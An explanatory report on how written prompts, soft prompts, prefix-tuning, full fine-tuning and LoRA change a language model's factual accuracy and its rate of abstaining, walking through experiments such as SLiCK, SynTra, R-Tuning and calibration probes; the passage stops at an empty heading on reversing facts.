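# Prompting and fine-tuning as ways of changing a language model's factual accuracy

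## What are prompting, soft prefixes and fine-tuning, and how is factuality measured?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training, during which it learns many facts. For example, given "The capital of France is", it puts most of the probability on "Paris". It also produces falsehoods just as fluently. A false answer is a wrong factual claim that a model states as an answer; much of the literature calls it a hallucination. Factuality is how often a model's factual claims are true, judged against the world rather than against a document the model was given.

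Developers can try to improve an existing model's factuality by changing its input, either with a better prompt or with a learned sequence of vectors placed before the question. They can also train the model further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers set during pre-training. Either approach can also change how often the model declines to answer, which makes factuality much harder to score.

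### One question on its way through the network

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Beats Music, owner, Apple). In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete queries such as "Beats Music is owned by".

The model, a transformer, first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the GPT-2 version that Geva and colleagues used and 28 in GPT-J. In each layer the vector at a given position receives two additions:

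new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention layer moves information between positions. Each position computes a "query" vector and compares it with the "key" vectors at its own position and every earlier one. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the update is the weighted sum of the "value" vectors at those positions. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are learned and stay the same from request to request, while the softmax weights are computed anew for each input. The word "attention" is used for both the matrices and the softmax weights, which causes a good deal of confusion.

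The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to widen it (typically fourfold), applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to its original size. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading this as a lookup, in which each row of the first matrix responds to some pattern in the input and the matching row of the second adds whatever usually follows that pattern. This is why feed-forward layers are often described as a store of associations. It remains one interpretation among others, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as such.

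After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in these two models. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw less probable tokens.

Geva and colleagues disabled parts of this computation to find where "Apple" comes from. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They also measured what share of the top 50 tokens readable from the subject's vector appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. In GPT-2, cancelling the early feed-forward updates cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%. So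 the early feed-forward layers add information associated with Beats Music to its vector, information about the relation reaches the final position, and attention then extracts the one attribute that fits the relation.

The same experiments indicate that attention heads store some facts themselves, as well as retrieving facts from feed-forward layers. In about 30% of the cases where GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, and 39% in GPT-J, some attention head encoded the link from subject to answer in its own weights. However, the method interprets intermediate vectors as vocabulary, which is an approximation. The experiments also included only queries that the model answered correctly, so they describe successful recall and provide little evidence about how false answers form.

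### What each method changes

A written instruction, such as "Answer briefly, and say so if you are unsure", is text placed before the question. A few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples, such as three questions about capitals with their answers. Answering from such examples is called in-context learning. In both cases, the added tokens are embedded and pass through the layers like any others, and later positions attend to them, but the model's weights don't change. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a transformer processes the operator's instructions, the user's question and the answer so far as one sequence, with no separate compartment for each.

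A soft prompt is a set of trainable vectors that need not correspond to words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed these vectors before the input embeddings and adjusted only them, using gradient descent to make the correct outputs more probable. For their largest model, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. The learned prompts were not interpretable, apart from the class labels that the team used to initialise some of the vectors.

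In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) learned a separate set of vectors for every layer, so that later tokens attend to a trained prefix throughout the network and not only at the input. One such prefix, for turning data tables into sentences, consisted of about 250,000 numbers. This report uses "soft prefix" for both soft prompts and prefix-tuning. Every written prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent set of layer-by-layer vectors, but the reverse is not true in either case. Prefix-tuning is therefore the most expressive of the three, though Petrov and colleagues prove that it is still less expressive than fine-tuning.

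Fine-tuning continues the training itself. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply questions with model answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, which means storing a complete new copy of the model for each purpose. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the economical version. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix W₀ and trained only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

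W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is very small. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 2 adjusts about 49,000. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can merge BA into W₀ without slowing the model, and can later subtract it to recover W₀.

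Experimenters choose which matrices receive the addition. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights and froze the feed-forward layers, mostly for simplicity. *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a Bayesian variant, describes LoRA as being added to every linear layer, including the feed-forward ones. Two experiments that both report "LoRA" may therefore have trained quite different parts of the network.

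| Method | What changes | What stays frozen | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Text ahead of the question | All weights | While the text remains in the input |
| Few-shot prompt | Text, with solved examples | All weights | While the examples remain in the input |
| Soft prompt | Learned vectors at the input | All original weights | For requests to which the operator attaches the vectors |
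| Prefix-tuning | Learned vectors at every attention layer | All original weights | For requests to which the operator attaches the vectors |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Nothing | For every request to that copy of the model |
| LoRA | A low-rank addition to chosen matrices | The original matrices during training | While the addition is merged or loaded |

### Known and unknown facts

Whether training adds a fact to a model or only brings it out depends on what the model already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced a test for this that much later work reuses, called SLiCK (sampling-based categorization of knowledge). It counts a fact as known if prompting can get the model to produce the answer.

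For each question they wrote ten different few-shot prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of the same relation (a question about where one place is comes after four questions about where other places are). Under each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones at temperature 0.5. That makes ten greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, and the fractions that are right decide the category:

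- HighlyKnown: every greedy answer is right. "Who founded Science of Mind?" brings out Ernest Holmes each time.
- MaybeKnown: some greedy answers are right and some wrong. For the capital of Toledo District the model gives Punta Gorda under some prompts and Belmopan under others.
- WeaklyKnown: no greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is. Asked what work Scott McGrew does, the model's greedy answers include film director and actor, and "journalist" turns up only in sampling.
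- Unknown: no answer of either sort is right. The place called Benedict is in Hubbard County, and the model offers Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

For PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, 24% of the questions were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so whether the model answers a MaybeKnown question correctly depends only on which four examples precede it in the prompt. For the WeaklyKnown questions, the right answer is somewhere in the model's distribution, but greedy decoding never produced it. Elicitation, which means bringing out knowledge or skill that a model already has rather than adding it, can work on questions in these two categories.

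The categories are estimates. One correct answer in 160 samples may be a lucky guess, especially when there are few plausible answers, and an eleventh prompt might have elicited a fact that the first ten did not. The labels also apply only to the model that was tested.

Other teams define known facts differently. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, count a fact as known if the model produces it in response to a single few-shot prompt. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, use a much stricter standard. They ran 20 trials per question, with three examples in each, and kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, dropping the two categories in between. They also excluded some HighlyKnown facts from the fine-tuning data. The model could answer all of these before training, so any drop in accuracy on them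 shows what the training damaged.

### Datasets and scores

Four names recur in the experiments, and Gong and colleagues use all of them:

- EntityQuestions consists of short questions that its makers generated from triples in Wikidata, the structured database related to Wikipedia.
- PopQA has similar short questions about entities that range from famous to obscure.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school, university and professional subjects.
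- FActScore is a measure for longer text such as biographies: it breaks the text into single claims and gives the share that a reference source supports.

The usual score on the short-answer sets is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. This can reject correct answers that are worded differently, but Gekhman and colleagues found that in their setting it closely tracked a more forgiving word-overlap score. MMLU can instead give credit for answers the model doesn't know, because a model that guesses among the four options will be right about a quarter of the time.

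Researchers also use the word "hallucination" differently. Gekhman and colleagues use falling accuracy on test questions as a proxy for it. Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions that the model got right before fine-tuning. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, count statements that a supplied document does not support. A summary can be faithful to a document that is itself wrong, so their results bear on factuality only indirectly.

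### Declining to answer

Abstention is declining to answer because the model lacks the information, as in "I don't know who designed that bridge." Safety refusal is declining because the model or its developers classify the request as harmful, as with instructions for making a nerve agent. Both can be worded the same way ("I can't help with that"), and a careless scorer will count them as the same. If fine-tuning makes a model more likely to decline medical questions, it will give fewer false medical answers without getting better at detecting when it lacks the information.

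When a model can abstain, a single accuracy figure also can't show both how often it answers correctly and how often it answers falsely. For example, a hypothetical model might at first answer all of 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. After some intervention, it gives 50 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and abstains on 35 questions. Its accuracy over all questions has fallen from 60% to 50%, but its precision on attempted questions (right answers divided by answers given) has risen from 60% to 50/65, or about 77%, and its false answers have dropped from 40 to 15.

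The model gives ten fewer right answers, so the result doesn't show that it knows more. But it did better than chance at choosing when to abstain. Thirty-five random abstentions would have left about 39 right answers and 26 wrong ones, with precision still at 60%. If no answer flipped between right and wrong, 25 of the 35 abstentions replaced wrong answers and ten replaced right ones.

Whether that change is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a false answer loses c points, the model scores 60 − 40c before the change and 50 − 15c after it. The changed model scores higher when c is above 0.4, so anyone who thinks a false answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer it. A leaderboard that counts only right answers will still rank it lower.

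### Local prompts, global fine-tuning

A prompt acts through attention within one request, while fine-tuning changes parameters that all requests share. Calling prompting "local" and fine-tuning "global" can mean at least three things, and the description can be true in one sense without being true in the others.

Prompting and fine-tuning can differ in scope, meaning how many requests the change reaches. A user's prompt affects one request, while a fine-tuned copy uses its new weights for every request. But scope depends largely on how the model is deployed. An operator can put the same system message (standing instructions ahead of every conversation) in front of millions of requests. Li and Liang suggest learning a separate prefix for each user, and Hu and colleagues note that a server can keep LoRA additions separate from the base weights and pick one per request. Experiments are needed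 to test for spillover, where a change aimed at some questions alters the answers to others. For example, training a model on facts it doesn't know can change its answers about facts it does know.

The claim can also be read as being about site, the part of the network where the change happens. On this reading, prompts work through attention and fine-tuning changes stored associations, presumably in the feed-forward layers. The terms are easy to confuse, because Geva and colleagues call attention updates "global", since they gather information from all positions, and feed-forward updates "local", the reverse of the claim's wording. The division is also doubtful. A prompt enters through attention, but every feed-forward layer above then processes altered vectors, and the original LoRA experiments fine-tuned models by changing only attention weights.

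The last meaning, kind, concerns whether a method selects among the things a model has stored or rewrites them. The MaybeKnown facts show that prompts can select among them. Fine-tuning does not clearly rewrite them, since Gekhman and colleagues conclude that it mostly teaches a model to make better use of what it learned in pre-training. A prompt can also supply a fact that the model never learned, which is neither selecting nor rewriting stored knowledge.

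Jones and colleagues trained either a soft prefix attached to the system message or all the model's weights on the same artificial task, retrieving names from a list. They then tested each approach on real tasks such as summarising meetings. They expected the prefix to transfer better because it would amount to "high-level instructions". The prefix leaves the model's weights unchanged, but they intended its effect to be global, changing the model's behaviour on every task.

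## Which method reduces false answers in direct comparisons, and what happens to abstention?

Jones and colleagues compared a written instruction, a soft prefix and full fine-tuning on the same models. The soft prefix lowered the rate of unsupported statements, while fine-tuning on the same data sometimes raised it. Most later studies leave out one of the three methods. In those studies, trained methods usually reduce false answers more than written instructions do, but much of the reduction comes from models attempting fewer questions.

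### A soft prefix against full fine-tuning

Checking a long summary for invented details is slow and expensive, so a developer can't do it at every training step. A short program can mark the name-retrieval task that Jones and colleagues used instead. Their method, SynTra, has four steps:

1. They generated lists of 100 random names and asked for the first five whose first name starts with, say, E. Any name in the answer that isn't on the list is an invention. The two original models, Orca and Vicuna (13 billion weights each), gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time.
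2. They placed ten trainable vectors, 51,200 numbers in all, after the embedded text of the system message. They trained these to make the one correct list more probable.
3. They mixed in 50,000 ordinary reading-comprehension prompts as reference data and penalised any departure from the original model's output on them. This was meant to stop the vectors from picking up incidental features of the names task.
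4. They attached the trained vectors to three real tasks: answering search queries from retrieved passages, summarising meetings, and writing clinical reports from conversations between doctors and patients.

They used the same data for full fine-tuning. Every version, including the untrained one, had a system message telling the model to be honest and conservative and to use only the supplied text. So any gain from the prefix comes on top of a sensible written instruction. GPT-4 judged the outputs, and a single unsupported detail was enough to fail one. The failure rates, averaged over the three real tasks, were:

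| Training | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None (written instruction only) | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, names task only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, names task and reference data | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| Soft prefix, names task only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| Soft prefix, names task and reference data | 18.3% | 33.4% |

Fine-tuning did make Orca worse, even with the reference data. Its failure rate rose from 12.2% to 19.6% on search queries and from 18.1% to 28.0% on meetings, and stayed at 47.0% on clinical reports. Fine-tuning Vicuna with the reference data, however, lowered its average failure rate to within 0.3 points of the prefix's result. Without that data, the prefix also raised Vicuna's failure rate on clinical reports from 50.2% to 83.1%. For Vicuna, then, using the reference data mattered far more than whether training adjusted the prefix vectors or the model's weights.

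The set-up also favoured the prefix. Jones and colleagues chose its learning rate and length by testing several options on Orca, but copied the fine-tuning settings from Vicuna's original training recipe. A lower learning rate or a low-rank update such as LoRA, which they didn't test, might have avoided some of the harm.

They did find one likely cause of it. Correct answers in the names task never contain a line break. After fine-tuning on that task alone, the share of Orca's clinical reports with a line break fell from 88% to 17%, although each report should have four headed sections. This is evidence that a habit from one narrow task can carry over to unrelated ones. The soft prefix left Orca's use of line breaks almost unchanged, but when trained on the names task alone, it cut Vicuna's share from 83% to 29%, so a prefix can also have this effect, at least in requests that include it.

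A model can also avoid unsupported details by writing less. Jones and colleagues checked for this by counting medical terms and quantities in the clinical reports. With the prefix and reference data, Orca's reports contained 19% fewer unsupported items and only 1.4% fewer supported ones, so omission explains little of its gain. Vicuna's reports contained 32% fewer unsupported items and 15% fewer supported ones, so omission explains more of its gain. The ranking of the two methods also depends partly on the measure. Orca with full fine-tuning and reference data had fewer unsupported items per report (6.3) than Orca with the prefix (8.0), even though it failed GPT-4's evaluation far more often.

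### A soft prompt trained to abstain

Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, applied a soft prompt to questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge and not from a supplied text. Their method, Responsible Contrastive Soft Prompting, has three aims: fewer false answers, more abstention under uncertainty, and no loss of right answers. For 8,600 questions they paired a right answer *f* with a plausible false one *h*, added an abstention *a* such as "I don't know", and trained the soft prompt to minimise

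(1 − μ)·CE(*a*) + μ·CE(*f*) − λ·CE(*h*) + β·KL

CE, or cross-entropy, is small when the model gives the target a high probability. Because CE(*h*) has a minus sign, training lowers the false answer's probability. KL measures how far the model's output has moved from the original model's. The weight μ starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.9 or 1, so training shifts from abstaining towards answering. To protect recall, a second loss on 27,000 trivia questions keeps only the right-answer and KL terms.

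This formula does not depend on whether the model knows the answer. Each of the 8,600 questions pushes the model towards both "I don't know" and the right answer, and any ability to tell when to abstain has to come from the balance between the two.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested pre-trained versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives results as percentages of all questions, first without the soft prompt and then with it.

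| Model and test | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, HaluEval | 38.0 → 39.0 | 58.0 → 55.0 | 4.0 → 6.0 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 30.9 → 31.3 | 67.7 → 65.9 | 1.4 → 2.8 |
| Gemma, WebQuestions | 55.0 → 56.0 | 40.0 → 37.3 | 5.0 → 6.7 |
| Gemma, MedHallu | 29.0 → 29.7 | 62.0 → 57.7 | 9.0 → 12.7 |
| Gemma, SimpleQA | 9.0 → 10.3 | 87.2 → 86.3 | 3.8 → 3.3 |
| Llama, HaluEval | 34.0 → 38.0 | 59.7 → 60.7 | 6.3 → 1.3 |
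| Llama, TruthfulQA | 22.1 → 24.9 | 76.5 → 71.4 | 1.4 → 3.7 |
| Llama, WebQuestions | 45.0 → 51.7 | 52.0 → 41.3 | 3.0 → 7.0 |
| Llama, MedHallu | 22.0 → 19.0 | 67.3 → 64.3 | 10.7 → 16.7 |
| Llama, SimpleQA | 6.7 → 7.3 | 90.7 → 92.0 | 2.7 → 0.7 |

Most of the changes are small. On the 217 TruthfulQA test questions, Gemma gave one more right answer, abstained three more times, and gave four fewer false answers. Siddiqui and colleagues report using 500 questions for each of the other tests, though most of the percentages are consistent with 300. With 300 questions, the sampling error on a single score is nearly three percentage points, about as large as many of the differences.

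On four of Gemma's five tests, false answers fell mostly because the model abstained more. On SimpleQA, where the models get about nine in ten questions wrong and abstention is most needed, both models abstained less with the soft prompt than without it. This seems inconsistent with the aim of abstaining when uncertain.

Llama's result on WebQuestions is the strongest in the table, with nearly seven percentage points more right answers and almost eleven fewer false ones. But a written prompt asking the model to make a plan and follow it did almost as well, with 50.3% right and 40.7% false, so the gain looks like a matter of eliciting what the model already knew. Some of the gain may also come from format, because the judge counted off-topic replies and repeated questions as false answers, and a pre-trained model produces these until something steers it towards short answers.

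The simplest written baseline was an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On Llama's medical questions, this cut false answers from 67.3% to 47.3%, a bigger drop than the soft prompt achieved anywhere. Right answers also fell, from 22.0% to 15.3%, and precision on attempted questions stayed at about 24.5%, so Llama would have done as well by abstaining at random. On TruthfulQA, the same instruction reduced Gemma's right answers by almost eight percentage points and slightly increased its false ones.

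The soft prompt beat all the written prompts on nine of the ten tests, on a score that combines accuracy over all questions with precision on attempted ones. Siddiqui and colleagues didn't compare its answers with those of any fine-tuned model, so the experiment gives no reason to think it is better than fine-tuning. They compared it with LoRA-type tuning only on the number of trainable parameters, which on Gemma was 1.16 million for the soft prompt and 148 million for LoRA-type tuning.

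### Abstention trained into the weights

Fine-tuning can take into account which questions the model gets wrong, which Siddiqui and colleagues' formula leaves out. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) put every training question to the original model and compared its answer with the correct one. In one version of their method, they kept the correct answer as the training target when the model had matched it, and otherwise replaced it with an expression of uncertainty. They then fine-tuned the model on these targets.

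On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model tuned to abstain attempted 44% of the test questions and got 87% of those right. The same model with ordinary fine-tuning, which used the correct answer as the target for every question, answered everything and got 66.5% right. Comparing these percentages overstates the abstaining model's advantage, because the 87% covers only the questions it attempted. Out of 100 questions, it gives about 38 right answers and 6 false ones, while the ordinary model gives about 67 and 33. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the abstaining model scores higher only when each false answer loses more than about one point.

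The tuned model mostly attempted questions that the original model could already answer. Before tuning, the model got 41.5% of all the questions right, but 78.5% of those that the tuned model later attempted. The tuned model got 87.1% of these right, so most of the improvement in accuracy comes from selecting questions and a smaller part from answering them better.

The tuned model also abstained on many questions that it could have learned to answer. Even if the ordinary model got all 44 questions that the tuned model attempted right, it must have got at least 22 of the other 56 right. Zhang and colleagues labelled a question unknown after one failed attempt by the original model, and a single attempt will misclassify many facts that Gekhman and colleagues would call MaybeKnown. Fine-tuning then taught the model to decline the kind of question it could often have answered after ordinary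 training.

Weaker models learned to abstain but not which questions to abstain on. The 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model attempted 5.8% of one set of MMLU questions and got 22% of those it attempted right, which is below chance.

The main version of Zhang and colleagues' method keeps every correct answer in the training data and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after each one. They scored it by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so abstaining more often can't raise the score. On ParaRel topics that appeared in training, the method barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning (94.4 against 94.0 for the largest model). On new topics, it scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning for the largest model (77.3 against 64.1) but lower for the model with 7 billion weights (74.6 against 78.1).

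The direct comparison with prompting used three sets of unanswerable questions, such as how long an invented animal lives. The baseline models were told in the prompt that they could refuse. The tuned 13-billion-parameter model declined 96% to 98% of the questions, depending on the set. With the prompt, the original model declined 5% to 28%, and a version with ordinary fine-tuning declined 2% to 12%. This fine-tuning clearly changed behaviour more than the instruction did. But every question called for a refusal, so a model that refuses everything would score 100%. The baselines were also 2023 models with no general training in following instructions, and a current chat model would probably refuse more often when told it could.

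In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain why the placement of the labels matters. During fine-tuning, a model can learn the right answers to familiar questions because it already has useful associations for them. It lacks those associations for unfamiliar questions, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model learns one "blind guess" that does best on average over the unfamiliar examples, and gives that guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

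They tested this on Llama 2 (7 billion weights) by changing only the labels. For multiple-choice questions, they made the correct answer B for half of the unfamiliar examples and C for the other half, while the familiar examples used all four letters equally. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

One experiment compared three models trained on trivia questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more false answers as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random, and it abstained at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar. For a model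 to learn to abstain selectively, the "I don't know" examples in its training data therefore have to be questions it can't answer.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers instead of on example answers, gave the same pattern. Kang and colleagues awarded 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the model abstained when there was no penalty for abstaining, but guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points, since a random guess among four options loses only 1.75 points on average.

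The training sets a default reply but doesn't add to or change the model's knowledge. The model also gives this reply to questions that weren't in the training data, but mostly to unfamiliar ones.

In a longer answer, a model can leave out a doubtful detail and keep the rest, which is a middle course between answering and abstaining. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to give low scores to claims it couldn't assess. Training with this reward raised the share of true claims from the 47% achieved by ordinary fine-tuning to 64% in biographies, and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. The number of true claims stayed the same or rose, so the model hadn't simply written less. When asked about the programme *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model invented a small yellow dog, while the retrained one described the programme as a series of short films with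 puppets.

Such gains may not extend far beyond the topics used in training. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two Llama chat models write several versions of biographies, then trained all the models' weights to prefer the version with fewer errors. On Llama 3, four of the five training algorithms they tried improved new biographies. Long answers on other topics improved only minimally, and accuracy fell by as much as 8.47% on short factual questions and questions with a false premise. Training also caused less than a third as many changes in word choice on other topics as on biographies. The new weights were used for every request, but they mostly affected requests like the training data.

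### Confidence instead of a fixed rule

R-Tuning fixes during training how readily the model abstains. Giving a probability that each answer is right would be more flexible, because an operator could choose the threshold for answering. With the same penalty c, answering is better on average than abstaining when that probability is above c/(1 + c), which is one half when c is 1 and three quarters when c is 3.

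*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting and fine-tuning as ways of estimating the probability that a model's answer is correct. One prompting method asked the model whether a proposed answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "True". Another asked the model to write its confidence as a percentage. The trained methods used about 20,000 of the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong. The simplest trained a probe, a small network that took the output of the frozen model's last layer as input. The strongest asked the model whether the answer was correct and fine-tuned its reply with LoRA.

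They scored these estimates by calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy. When there is no gap, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance.

On an open-ended version of MMLU, prompting gave poorly calibrated confidence. Stronger base models didn't improve its calibration and raised its AUROC only slightly, and the best prompted model scored far below the weakest fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning needed only about 1,000 graded answers to beat prompting. Confidence written as a percentage separated right from wrong answers better than the other untrained methods and about as well as the weaker trained ones, but it was badly calibrated.

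Kapoor and colleagues used one set of weights to answer and another to estimate confidence, so the answers didn't change. The gain can only help an operator decide which answers to keep, and can't come from new knowledge.

In these experiments, the probe was enough to beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, so the frozen network already contained usable information about its own errors. Open-ended questions needed LoRA, which changes the network's internal vectors. A later section covers what these internal signals have in common with those behind a refusal.

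The trained estimator partly learns which questions are hard. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in its training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks, the estimator could learn only from the questions, and it still did about as well as a probe. Mistral, a different model, was also better at predicting Llama 2's errors than Llama 2 was. Evidently, an estimator can be useful without special access to what a particular model knows.

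### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made it easier to distinguish what a model knows from how cautious it is. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) splits the test questions into those the original model got right and those it got wrong, then scores the trained model on each group. Abstaining is a loss in the first group and a gain in the second, so separate scores keep the two from offsetting each other.

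By these measures, written prompts mostly make models abstain more often, whether or not a question is answerable. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) covers questions about a robot's surroundings, so it is evidence about prompting rather than factual recall. With a prompt, models abstained on 75.9% of unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%, but the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, and overall accuracy stayed near 60%. On a second set of questions, the more detailed of two prompts raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 27.2% to 99.5%, while accuracy fell to nearly half its original value.

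Few-shot prompts can have the same effect. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), examples with the reply "No Answer" made a small Qwen model abstain more often both when it should and when it shouldn't. The questions were about dates and time periods and came with a text.

*Dr. No* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, calls an abstention prompt "a coarse global control". On one benchmark, the prompt greatly improved the handling of unanswerable questions, but accuracy on the answerable ones collapsed. "Global" here refers to the range of questions affected. Although a prompt lasts for only one request, it can easily affect a wider range of questions than fine-tuning does.

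Fine-tuning for abstention has similar problems. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes two common failures, in which models decline too often or continue to give false answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measures the first with a benchmark of 1,000 questions that models can answer using both retrieved documents and their own knowledge. It includes two versions of Trust-Align, a model fine-tuned to abstain. In the 3-billion-weight version, fine-tuning raised the rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions and its answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The 7-billion-weight version showed the same pattern. Every configuration without this training attempted at least 78.7% of the answerable questions.

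These models were trained in other set-ups, so the result shows how well trained abstention transfers to this benchmark. A model trained for the benchmark might do better. Still, fine-tuning here increased abstention with much the same drawbacks as a cautious prompt.

More capable models don't reliably abstain better. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models of mid-2025 on a large collection of unanswerable and underspecified questions. Abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of known unknowns to almost none on a medical set, and larger models were no better at it. More accurate models abstained better on maths problems with missing information but worse on questions about events after their training data ended. A carefully written system prompt helped, though *AbstentionBench* concludes that reliable abstention probably needs better reasoning about evidence. Models released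 since then may abstain better, but a higher accuracy score alone wouldn't show it.

Some measured abstention may not reflect uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports tests on three frontier commercial models and two families of open models, using true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. Adding "Unknown" to the options made models abstain on questions that had an answer. They chose the extra option just as often when it was "Triangular" or "Cerulean", so they were responding to its presence and not its meaning. The paper attributes this habit to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, so adding the option to a prompt has this effect only because of earlier training.

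## Does a new fact work differently when it is given in the prompt and when it is trained in?

A model can usually repeat a new fact from its prompt, reverse it and combine it with other facts, but it tends to abandon the fact when someone disputes it. If developers train the same fact into the weights using only a few similar sentences, the model can often do little more than complete those sentences. Training on thousands of varied documents removes much of this weakness and also makes the fact hard to dislodge. Researchers have tested soft prefixes much less, but these seem to share the weaknesses of narrow fine-tuning.

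Most of these experiments use invented facts, which the model can't already know, so they are evidence about adding knowledge, not about eliciting knowledge it already has. Several use the invented fact that a woman called Daphne Barrington directed a work called *A Journey Through Time*.

### Repeating a fact

A model can repeat a fact from a written prompt just by copying it, but a soft prefix has to store the fact in a few learned vectors. In *Novel-WD*, Méloux and Cerisara (2024) measured how many facts a prefix can hold. They took 338 facts recently added to Wikidata, wrote one training sentence for each, and trained prefixes for BLOOMZ, a model with 7.1 billion weights. They then tested whether the model could complete five rewordings of each sentence with the right name or value. Without a prefix, it did so 3% to 6% of the time.

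| Facts per prefix | One position, first layer | 20 positions, first layer | One position, all 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4% | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| 3 | 29.1% | 31.5% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| 20 | 12.3% | 19.9% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 7.6% | 11.6% | 27.5% |
| 200 | 5.5% | 6.3% | 10.1% |

Spreading the prefix over every layer helped much more than making it longer. Even a prefix with 100 positions on the first layer reached only 36.5%. No version stored more than a few dozen facts at all well. When a prefix was trained on a single fact, the training loss nearly always fell close to zero, so the prefix had learned its training sentence. But only 54% of the smallest single-fact prefixes enabled the model to complete any of the rewordings.

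Méloux and Cerisara conclude that prefixes learn new facts better than LoRA does. Their LoRA models peaked at 20.4%, although LoRA trained 480 times as many parameters as the smallest prefix. However, they used the same settings for both methods, including a starting learning rate of 0.03. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used 0.00006 for LoRA on a model of similar size. LoRA might well have done better with settings tuned for it, so this comparison is weak evidence that prefixes learn new facts better.

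The prefixes also affected answers to questions unrelated to the new facts. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose from 75.7% to between 81% and 86%. Méloux and Cerisara suspect that training on Wikipedia-like sentences pushed the model towards a factual style, but they didn't test this.

### Reversing a fact

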